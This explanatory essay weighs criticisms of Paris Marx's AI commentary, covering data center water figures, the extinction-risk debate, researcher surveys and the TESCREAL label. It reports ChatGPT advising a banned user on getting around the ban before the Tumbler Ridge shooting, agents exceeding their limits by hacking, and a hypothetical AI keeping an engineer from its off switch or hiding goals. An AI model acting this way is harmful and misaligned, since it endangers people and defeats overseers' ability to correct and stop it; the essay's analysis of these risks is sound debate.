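# Criticisms of Paris Marx's AI commentary and their replies

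## What Paris Marx argues about AI, and who objects

Paris Marx is a Canadian journalist and critic of the technology industry who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and writes the newsletter *Disconnect*. His book *Road to Nowhere* is about Silicon Valley's ideas about transport. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, much of his work has focused on AI. In 2024 he made *Data Vampires*, a four-part podcast series on the giant data centers behind AI. The series grew into a book, *Hyperscale: The Ambition and Excess of Big Tech's Data Empires*, which came out in October 2026. He reran the series that year as *Data Vampires Redux* to mark the book, which the *Financial Times* longlisted for its business book of the year. According to a promotional listing for the book, Rightsdesk's *Too Much Compute*, the podcast had 25,000 listeners an episode.

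Marx argues that AI already harms workers, users and the towns that host its data centers, and that talk of AI wiping out humanity is a fantasy that suits the companies selling AI. The debate over this view uses several terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. AI safety is research and advocacy to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, much of it focused on loss of human control.

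### AI as a political project

Marx's political argument is his strongest because it would still hold if AI worked very well. He made it in a December 2024 Disconnect essay, *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, which answered the journalist Casey Newton's attack on AI skeptics. The core of the argument comes from the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who calls AI "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and toward central structures of power. Alkhatib argues that something counts as "AI" because of the project it serves, almost regardless of the technique it uses, and he traces that project to the military funding of the 1950s and 60s. He adds that people who promise to "democratize" AI usually mean that they will sell it to more customers.

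If a welfare office replaced its caseworkers with a software company's scoring system, claimants would lose the person they could argue with. The company and the agency that hired it would control the decision, whether the scores were good or bad. Better scores might even make that control harder to take back. Marx extends the worry to the state's use of force. In *Tech Titans Won't Save Us*, Donald interviewed him about the deepening ties between the technology industry and the military.

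Marx argues that the public puts up with this because the industry gets to choose the words used to describe it. He relies on the journalist Sam Harnett's study of gig economy coverage in the 2010s, which found that reporters adopted phrases like "sharing economy", framed stories in ways friendly to the companies, and let taxi and delivery firms pass as "tech", which hid their actual business. Marx argues that this coverage helped Uber weaken workers' rights and taxi regulation. His other example is cryptocurrency, where he cites Newton's statement in January 2024 that he deeply regretted having tried to keep an open mind about it.

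This is a good reason to check what AI companies say, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself. Reporters who were wrong about crypto can still be right about AI, so each claim about what AI does needs its own test.

Marx also draws on two older sources of dissent. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Their name became an insult for people who fear technology, but Marx claims it proudly because he thinks the industry rewrote the history of a just struggle over who gains from machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, spent his later life warning against his own field. Marx quotes him on people whose "compulsion to play God" overwhelms their ability to foresee consequences, and applies this description to executives who dream of AGI. The Luddites support Marx's case better than Weizenbaum does, because we can check who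 gains from a machine, whereas the executives' motives don't tell us whether AGI is possible.

### Data centers and the water dispute

Marx extends his argument about power to the land, electricity and water that data centers use. In *The True Cost of AI*, which comes from a 2025 panel talk, he counts about 430 "hyperscale" centers (the largest kind) worldwide in 2018 and 1,136 by the end of 2024, with another 504 under construction or planned. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own about half of them. Centers such as Google's use an average of 550,000 gallons of water a day, mostly for cooling, and companies seeking lower costs often build in dry places such as Arizona and parts of Spain. He says one center needs a lot of water and power, but five or ten in the same area strain local supplies in a way that is hard to ignore.

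His main example on electricity is Ireland, where data centers use 21 percent of the metered supply. He also says that data centers, crypto and AI together used about 460 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2022, and compares this with France's total energy use. The comparison is inaccurate because that figure is close to France's electricity use alone, and the country's total energy use is several times larger.

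He ends by asking who gets to decide which technologies society builds and how much computing anyone needs. He thinks the public should decide democratically, and that people probably need far less computing than the companies want them to believe. The promotional website for Marx's *Hyperscale* (2026) says the greatest threat is "not the specter of AI overlords but a global environmental disaster".

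The most detailed objection to the water part comes from Andy Masley. He is a former physics teacher who, as Pirate Wires (2025) reported, was working as a director for a group in Washington devoted to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. People at parties kept scolding him for using ChatGPT, so he looked up the numbers. Masley, in *The AI water issue is fake*, starts from the roughly 132 billion gallons of fresh water that the United States consumes each day, where "consumes" means that the water evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source. His figures for 2023 are these:

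| | Gallons a day | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers, with the power plants that supply them | 200–250 million | about 0.2% |
| All data centers, on site only | 50 million | 0.04% |
| AI's part, with power plants | 40–50 million | 0.04% |
| AI's part, on site only | about 10.6 million | 0.008% |

For the AI rows, Masley assumes that AI used about a fifth of data centers' water because it used about a fifth of their electricity. He says this estimate has large error bars.

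Masley's 0.2 percent is probably too low, judging by other numbers in the same essay. He says in one place that cooling takes about a fifth as much water as generating the electricity, but later gives 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour for cooling and 4.52 liters at the power plant, which makes the total 10.4 times the on-site figure. Multiplying the 50 million gallons used on site by 10.4 gives 520 million, or about 0.4 percent. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for electricity in 2023, and adding the cooling water brings the share to nearly 0.5 percent. The 0.2 percent may therefore need doubling, but the share would still be very small, so Masley's national point holds.

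It also holds under the forecasts. He expects on-site water use to reach 150 million gallons a day by 2030. The Water Foundation, which is far more worried than he is, gives a range equivalent to roughly 165 to 300 million gallons a day, or 0.12 to 0.23 percent of the country's current consumption.

National averages don't show whether a particular area has enough water. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that data centers' water use is not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but that building them where water is already short is "gonna be a big problem". Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory paper on AI and water, thinks people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computers, and doubts that water used by power plants should be counted. He still says that each project needs its own assessment. Demand also peaks in hot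 weather, which yearly figures don't show. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, and households can end up paying for bigger pipes and treatment plants.

Masley also makes a local argument, which is better than his critics tend to allow. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, he puts data centers at 0.12 percent of water use and golf courses at 3.8 percent, and he calculates that data centers bring in about fifty times as much tax per gallon. He objects to maps that mark every data center in a dry region with a red dot, because the dots don't show how much water each building uses. He found one place where data centers seem to have helped push up household water bills. In Newton County, Georgia, the water authority lists a second Meta campus among its reasons for bringing forward expensive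 upgrades. Bills there rose from about $73 a month in 2015 to $85 in 2025, partly because of inflation. He says the county's famous dry wells were caused by sediment that construction stirred up before the data center opened.

Much of the disagreement between Marx and Masley shrinks when their numbers are compared. The utility in Masley's home town supplies 16,000 people with 1.4 million gallons of water a day. At that rate, Marx's average Google data center would use about as much water as 6,000 people, and a cluster of ten would use as much as 60,000. One center would have little effect on Phoenix's water supply, but a cluster of ten would certainly strain a small county with a falling water table. Marx's claim about local strain is sound in this form, but he gives the gallons without a comparison, which is the habit Masley criticizes.

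Karen Hao, not Marx, made the best-known mistake in this dispute. Hao, a journalist whose *Empire of AI* covers similar topics, wrote that a Google data center planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times the water consumed by the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, saw that this could not be right. Google's filing allowed for 169 liters a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year. Hao divided that by 5.1 million liters for the whole municipality, which would leave each resident about a fifth of a liter a day, less than a person needs to stay alive. The municipal figure was almost certainly in cubic meters, which are a thousand liters each, so the true ratio is close to one.

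Hao thanked Masley publicly and had corrected the book by December 2025. Her own source material confirmed a thousandfold error. Masley calls it 4,500-fold, because he expects the data center to use only a fifth of its permitted maximum and measures that against a larger estimate of the town's use. WIRED pointed out that even the corrected number is large, since one building had permission to draw as much water as a whole town in a country more than a decade into a drought. Google dropped the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Hao has since praised *Hyperscale*, but the mistake was hers and is not evidence about Marx's figures.

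Allies of Marx's position have answered Masley with mixed success. Belshaw, in *Oh I'm using more energy. I should really try to reduce it*, calls his comparisons "whataboutism" and says that companies push AI into so many products that users have little choice. The second point is fair, but Belshaw supports it with a United Nations projection that AI's water demand will reach 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters in 2027. According to the underlying study, only about a tenth of that would evaporate. The scholar Kate Crawford, in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, describes a technology industry campaign to dispute AI's water use. Her claim has some basis, since an industry coalition has used the golf comparison and shared one of Masley's posts. Masley denies taking industry money, and taking it would not affect whether his arithmetic is correct.

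The objection doesn't apply to two parts of Marx's case, electricity and who decides where data centers go. Masley sets electricity aside in the water essay and calls its problems "very real". The two men disagree more about who should decide than about water use. Masley wants ecologists, economists and city officials to do it, "not everyday voters shouting down local meetings with misleading statistics", while Marx wants voters to decide. Voters have begun to weigh in. Local campaigns stopped 20 projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026, by the Water Foundation's count, and DCD's *NBC exit poll* story that November reported that 56 percent called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

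### Three groups of objectors

Most people who object to views like Marx's treat water as a side issue. AI safety advocates believe that AI may match and then far exceed human abilities, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems do what people want. A system that can outthink its makers might not let them correct a mistake, so the advocates want this problem solved before such a system is built. Many of them accept that AI does harm now. They complain that critics like Marx, who returned to the subject in a September 2026 article, treat warnings of a possible catastrophe as a sales pitch.

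Effective altruists want harms counted and compared, because money and attention spent on a small problem are not available for a large one. Masley's golf course comparison is a typical example. Many effective altruists also give weight to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. On this view, humanity could last for millions of years, so the loss from its early end would be far greater than the deaths at the time, and even a small chance of that deserves serious effort to prevent. The Rightsdesk listing for Marx's book calls longtermism a "faux philosophy". Effective altruists object to such dismissals, and to critics who group them under "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements concerned with the future.

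Supporters of the technology think that AI is already useful, that it will bring growth and scientific progress, and that slowing it down also harms people. They think Marx underrates what the systems can do, but they also have little patience with AI safety. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they criticize people who say such efforts will destroy the world. A safety advocate and a founder of Mechanize may both think Marx is wrong about AI's abilities but disagree about almost everything that should be done as a result.

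Criticism that names Marx is hard to find. Masley's water essay criticizes Hao, *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and the video outlet More Perfect Union, but never mentions Marx. Much of the other criticism is aimed at left-wing AI skeptics as a group. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that "disliking something and ignoring it are different activities", and that only one of them puts people in a position to act. It treats Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns about AI's dangers, as an exception on the left. The charge of ignoring AI doesn't fit Marx, who has just published a book on the subject.

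## The charge of dismissing catastrophic risk

AI safety advocates accept that Marx pays attention to AI but complain that he won't consider whether it could kill everyone, a question that was widely reported on in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced his post, which added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction through AI in the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI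 safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The news site Zeteo then ran two opposing essays. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argued that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like today's methods, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. A day later, Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, said this sounded like the plot of a blockbuster and advised caution about the industry's warnings. This is the closest Marx and a safety advocate have come to a direct exchange, though Soares published first and so wasn't answering Marx.

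Marx returned to the subject on September 25 in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026). He says that the danger is science fiction, like HAL 9000 and *The Terminator*, and that it depends on chatbots gaining sentience. He also says that talk of the danger makes the companies' products look more capable than they are and pulls regulators away from "tangible harms" toward scenarios that will never happen.

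Marx could be right that warnings of catastrophe flatter the AI industry and distract from its present harms, and still be wrong about the danger. A claim can be both advertising and true, as when an arms dealer boasts that a missile can flatten a city block.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Marx's main example of a harm that deserves attention is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. The shooter killed their mother and brother, then went to the town's secondary school and killed five students and a teacher.

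Our knowledge of ChatGPT's part comes from journalists. Marx recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that people at OpenAI had worried about the violent scenarios this user was exploring. The company banned the user, but its leaders decided not to tell the authorities. On September 24 *Mother Jones* described a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI had not banned. The user had asked the chatbot how to avoid another ban, and it advised presenting scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places. According to this reporting, it helped the user plan the attack over the next eight months. On the morning of the shooting, the user asked what time of day school shootings tend to happen.

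Marx goes further and writes that OpenAI could have stopped the attack, which is still an allegation. Victims, their families and the province are suing OpenAI, which denies blame. To prove Marx's point, the plaintiffs would have to show that the police would have acted on a report and that acting would have prevented the deaths. They would also have to separate what the chatbot contributed from what the shooter would have done anyway. Any search engine could have answered the question about the time of day, but it is much harder to excuse a product that gives a banned user advice on getting around the ban.

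The case supports Marx's view that regulators have urgent work to do now. It has no bearing on whether a far more capable system could escape human control, but if anything it helps the safety advocates. OpenAI banned a dangerous user, and then, if *Mother Jones* is right, its own product explained how to get past the company's checks. People who fear superintelligence fear a similar failure in a system that can do far more damage.

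### Fiction, sentience and goals

A story's appearance in a film has little bearing on whether it can happen. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" destroying cities in a 1914 novel, and physicists built such bombs thirty-one years later. But most of what science fiction describes never happens, so a resemblance to science fiction doesn't help the safety advocates either.

Marx's better argument is that people in the technology industry have spent more than a decade deluding themselves that these storylines are close to coming true. Gripping stories may well make a weak case feel strong. This explains how someone could come to believe in the danger without good reasons, but we have to examine their reasons to know whether they are good.

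Marx's claim about sentience misdescribes the people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote a long article on the extinction debate for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, summarizes their view in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, though he wasn't writing about Marx. He explains that they expect an AI to treat humans as an obstacle to whatever it is trying to do, not to "wake up" or "turn evil". He borrows Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project, who doesn't hate ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded.

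Suppose a company gives an AI system a long job and an engineer plans to switch the system off halfway through. If the system compares plans only by how likely they are to get the job done, it will rank a plan that keeps the engineer away from the switch above one that doesn't. For this to happen, the system needs to be good at planning, have a target that leaves out something people care about, and be hard to stop, but it doesn't need to have feelings.

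Skeptics often reply that we could just unplug a dangerous AI. Lovely thinks that a model capable of threatening humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. This argument is about money and politics, and Marx should be sympathetic to it, having spent years describing how hard it is to make technology companies stop anything.

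Lovely's argument has a gap because it assumes that a very capable system would pursue its target ruthlessly, whereas today's chatbots mostly do what people ask and accept correction. Developers also have little reason to build a ruthless system on purpose, so somebody has to show that ruthlessness could arise by accident, which the ant example doesn't do.

Richard Seymour takes up this gap in his essay for Jacobin and treats the theory more carefully than Marx does. He traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a machine can become more capable without becoming more ethical, and training can leave it with a goal that nobody intended. The machine would then have reasons to hide the goal, protect itself and gather resources. Seymour objects that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. Researchers talk about its "goals" because the word helps them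 predict its behavior. He argues that the doom story then treats this figure of speech as a real cause that can produce new goals.

This is a serious objection, but I don't think a sharp line between real and figurative goals makes the danger go away.

However, a figurative goal can also produce new goals. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself. Nobody programmed it to protect its queen, but it does, because a player who loses the queen usually loses the game. It has no inner life, but it can still beat human players. Seymour adds that a language model doesn't persist over time, but companies now run these models as agents, which work for hours, keep notes and use other software. It remains an open question whether such agents would protect themselves as AlphaZero protects its queen, and calling their goals figurative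 doesn't answer it.

In 2026, news outlets reported incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits set for them, in some cases by hacking. Marx discussed the incidents in November with Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher at Cambridge. The notes to Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026) blame the companies' "poor systems management" and treat the talk of "rogue" AI as a story that has grown up around the incidents. This is a fair point about responsibility, because a company facing a lawsuit would much prefer a phrase like "the AI went rogue", which sounds like bad luck, to an admission that it negligently gave a program access it shouldn't have had.

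But bad management and dangerous behavior can go together. If a zoo leaves a gate open and a tiger escapes, the zoo is at fault and the tiger is still dangerous. The larger argument depends on how agents behave when competent precautions are in place. Marx and Salvaggio have the better explanation if ordinary precautions, such as narrower permissions, reliably end the incidents, while the safety advocates do if more capable agents keep finding ways around competent precautions.

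### Sincerity and the sales pitch

The best-known defense of the companies' sincerity comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and is a leading figure in rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) criticizes "cynical commentators" who think the warnings are hype, a distraction from present harms, or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Marx's September article contains the first two ideas. Alexander calls all of them "clearly false" and offers three arguments.

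He first says that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted higher priority for AI safety research.

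The survey is the 2024 round of a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote to answer complaints about the method, lists earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round, which went to more people, asked 2,778 researchers about extinction in several ways, which gives a sense of how much the wording matters. For one version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered it.

 

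Those two figures differ because a minority gave very high answers, which pulled up the average. The same paper asked a similar question of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, so the result depends heavily on who is asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported another complaint, that asking about extinction itself promotes the idea. It is also unclear whether opinion has moved much, since nearly half of the researchers in the 2022 round, which Lovely cites, already gave a 10 percent chance or more.

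Even with these doubts, the survey makes it very hard to argue that the companies invented the fear. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described another survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Alexander's figures don't establish his stronger claim, "just as concerned", because they don't compare academics with company staff. The survey question he quotes also sets no deadline and counts disempowerment as well as extinction, whereas Hubinger's 10 percent was for extinction within a decade.

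Alexander says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions two sentences earlier, so Bengio is the better example of an outsider. Hinton belongs with Coxon and with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. People who risk that much money probably mean what they say.

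Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, can't have made up his fear of superintelligence to promote a company he hadn't yet founded. Amodei was debating the risk with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he publicly worried about an arms race between developers. But an old belief can still be good for business. Lovely quotes Sam Altman, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, saying that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

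Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Polling gives him some support. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans held that view and 8 percent said that AI was moving too slowly. As a campaign to win over the public, the warnings have gone badly. But Marx has investors in mind. According to the subtitle of his Zeteo essay, these stories "impress potential investors", who might find a technology more appealing because it frightens other people.

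All three of Alexander's arguments are about whether the people giving the warnings believe them, and a sincere person can be wrong. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University and shares much of Marx's outlook, writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the warnings aren't just marketing and that the insiders really do believe they may end humanity. But he sees no reason for the rest of us to believe them. He says nearly all of them come from the same rationalist circles and talked one another into the same conclusions. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. The objection is much weaker against 1,580 conference researchers, most of whom have no known tie to rationalism.

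Other allies of Marx's position attack the insiders' judgment. According to its summary, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided views on AI* (Marx, 2024) had already argued that Hinton's contributions to AI don't mean he knows where it is going. That's true, since inventing something and forecasting its effects are different skills. The same is true of Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, who isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If we discount worried experts because they have money at stake, we have to discount unworried ones for the same reason.

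Seymour's version of the motive argument holds up best against Alexander because it doesn't require anyone to lie. He uses the term "criti-hype", coined by the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he argues that their belief still signals to investors that this is the most important technology in the world. It also gives the companies a reason to keep building, namely that worse people will get there first if the conscientious ones stop. He is right that the belief can have these effects, but it is unclear how much money it brings in, since investors have plenty of ordinary reasons to invest in software that people pay for.

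Marx's claim that the warnings make the product look impressive is plausible, and he can make it without accusing anyone of fraud. But it doesn't justify "never". In the 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of a catastrophe at only 5 percent, but most people would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing. To dismiss the risk altogether, Marx needs a reason to put it near zero, and the companies' motives aren't one.

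### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about different risks.

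The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern overall. If reading about extinction distracted people from other problems, the experiments should have shown it, at least in the short run.

The October poll fits this result. About 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

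Both findings are limited because they measure public opinion, while Marx was complaining about politicians and the media. People can easily tell a pollster that they are very worried about two things, but legislators have limited time for hearings and editors have limited front-page space. The experiments measured what readers think after seeing a headline, so they can't show how a month of such headlines affects what a committee chair does.

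Marx's episode with Salvaggio raises a more specific worry, which the experiments don't address. According to the notes from Tech Won't Save Us, the rules companies propose in response to the "all-powerful AI" story make it harder to push for real solutions to existing harms. This could well happen. A law requiring tests before a company trains a more powerful model would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, but a law requiring companies to report dangerous users to the police might have. However, a law that opened the companies to outside inspectors could help with both existing harms and catastrophic risks.

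Karpf also distrusts rules that the industry writes for itself, and expects the companies to drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. Yet he tells readers to use the warnings as one more argument for halting data center construction, the cause Marx cares about most, but cautions them against treating the insiders as reliable allies.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the most prominent left-wing politician in the United States to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, has already tried to combine the two causes. He hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation" with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns about that risk. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who share Marx's view of AI hype, devoted an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 to criticizing the event. Bender called the recording "really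 a horrifying artifact", and Hanna objected to its focus on "existential riskers" and the idea that automation is all-important.

Their irritation is understandable, because the hour spent with Tegmark could have gone to a warehouse worker or a family from Tumbler Ridge. But Sanders had also called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, so his interest in extinction risk hasn't made him forget the harms that Marx writes about. He is only one senator, and an unusual one, so a better test of Marx's claim would be to count the hearings and bills that Congress devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of September 2026.

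## The charge of treating rival groups as one movement

Soares expects superintelligence to kill everyone, while the founders of Mechanize dismiss such predictions as unfalsifiable. Critics who share Marx's outlook often place both in a single movement, which they call TESCREAL. Safety advocates and effective altruists object that this groups them with their opponents.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres invented the name. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2020, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for that site. It covers seven movements or beliefs, and the dates here come from Globaia, which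 has summarized Gebru and Torres's work for a general audience:

| Part | Main idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds | The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957; the modern movement dates from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, driven by technology and free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
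| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon change the world faster than we can comprehend | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller followed in 2005 |
| Cosmism | Our descendants, merged with machines, should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning can show where money and work do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
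| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Oxford, late 2010s |

Torres regards extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variants of transhumanism. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism fit less neatly. Someone can study their own biases, or give a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets, without wanting to live forever or merge with a machine.

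### What Gebru and Torres claim

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. As Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their answer in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the seven ideologies share members, a history that goes back to the eugenics movement, and an almost religious expectation that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. The ideologies also share rich backers. Gebru and Torres count tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

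The history is mostly accurate. In the 1990s Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the Extropians' email list. Yudkowsky went on to found LessWrong, Bostrom became a leading longtermist, and Goertzel popularized the term "artificial general intelligence". Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference.

The link to eugenics needs more care. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, but that is little evidence about the views of anyone alive today. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the idea of correlation to statistics, and using it every day doesn't make medical researchers eugenicists.

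The later evidence is more troubling. Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They point to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, as an existential risk. They also describe a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on people, in which anyone with an average IQ would lose points and people working on poverty or climate would score low. This evidence is a good reason to distrust some prominent figures and at least one institution, but it doesn't show that ordinary LessWrong readers hold such views or that the case for worrying about AI depends on them.

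Gebru and Torres's best argument is that AGI can't be properly tested. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can write the list of tests it must pass. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build systems with a defined purpose instead. Many safety advocates would agree that nobody knows how to make AGI safe. The argument doesn't depend on the groups' ancestry, so a reader can accept it without accepting TESCREAL as a category.

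### What Marx says and what his guests say

Marx has hosted both Torres and Gebru on the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* for years. Torres discussed longtermism and its appeal to billionaires in the episode *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, and Gebru appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The notes to the 2025 episode, *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era*, direct listeners to her work with Torres on the acronym TESCREAL.

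The fullest explanation came in December 2023, in the Tech Won't Save Us episode *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose efforts to slow it. Torres called their quarrel with the longtermists a "family dispute". Torres said that on a map of ideologies measuring five feet by four, the two groups would be about an inch apart, while researchers on AI's present harms, such as Gebru and Bender, would be three feet away.

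The map is Torres's, though Marx called the account "incredibly insightful". Marx's own remarks in that episode are about the industry's leaders. He said their ideas offer "a real view from the top of the pyramid" and flatter people who have already won. In the Tech Won't Save Us episode *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, he told Gebru that longtermism seemed to present a "fundamentally inhuman future", designed by people cut off from everyday problems.

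Marx also understood the split. He told Torres that one side thinks AGI is coming and wants regulation because it is afraid, while the other wants to "take off all the guardrails". He put Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with the accelerationists.

### The case against the label

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, is the most thorough criticism of the acronym, though it never mentions Marx. Brennan grants that the label has a use, because it captures assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose manifesto lists existential risk among its enemies, thinks delay will lead to deaths. Both assume that AI will determine much of the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom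 a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

Brennan objects that Torres moves from these shared assumptions to shared beliefs, as if anyone who holds one of the seven ideologies holds them all. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about AI risk and reject transhumanism. Torres does sometimes make such distinctions, and told Marx that a number of effective altruists think longtermism is "nuts". But using one acronym for all seven ideologies makes it hard to keep them distinct.

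Brennan also accuses Torres of mistaking thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. If a speck does any harm, and harms add up, then enough specks outweigh the torture. Torres offered this to Marx's listeners as an example of where rationalism leads. Brennan replies that the scenario couldn't happen, because there aren't that many people or that much dust, and that moral philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to test their principles.

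This works for the dust specks, but people have acted on some of these arguments. Effective altruists took high-paying jobs to give the money away. Most of them harmed nobody, but the most famous, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, committed an enormous fraud. Yudkowsky also supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI in breach of it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan says that governments have weighed such risks since 1945 and that any ban needs enforcement. Both points are true, but Yudkowsky is proposing an actual policy, and Torres is entitled to be alarmed by it.

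Brennan's last argument is that Torres would halt technological progress, which would be terrible for premature babies and disabled people who depend on machines. Whether or not this argument works against Torres, it is weak against Marx, who wants the public to choose which technologies to build.

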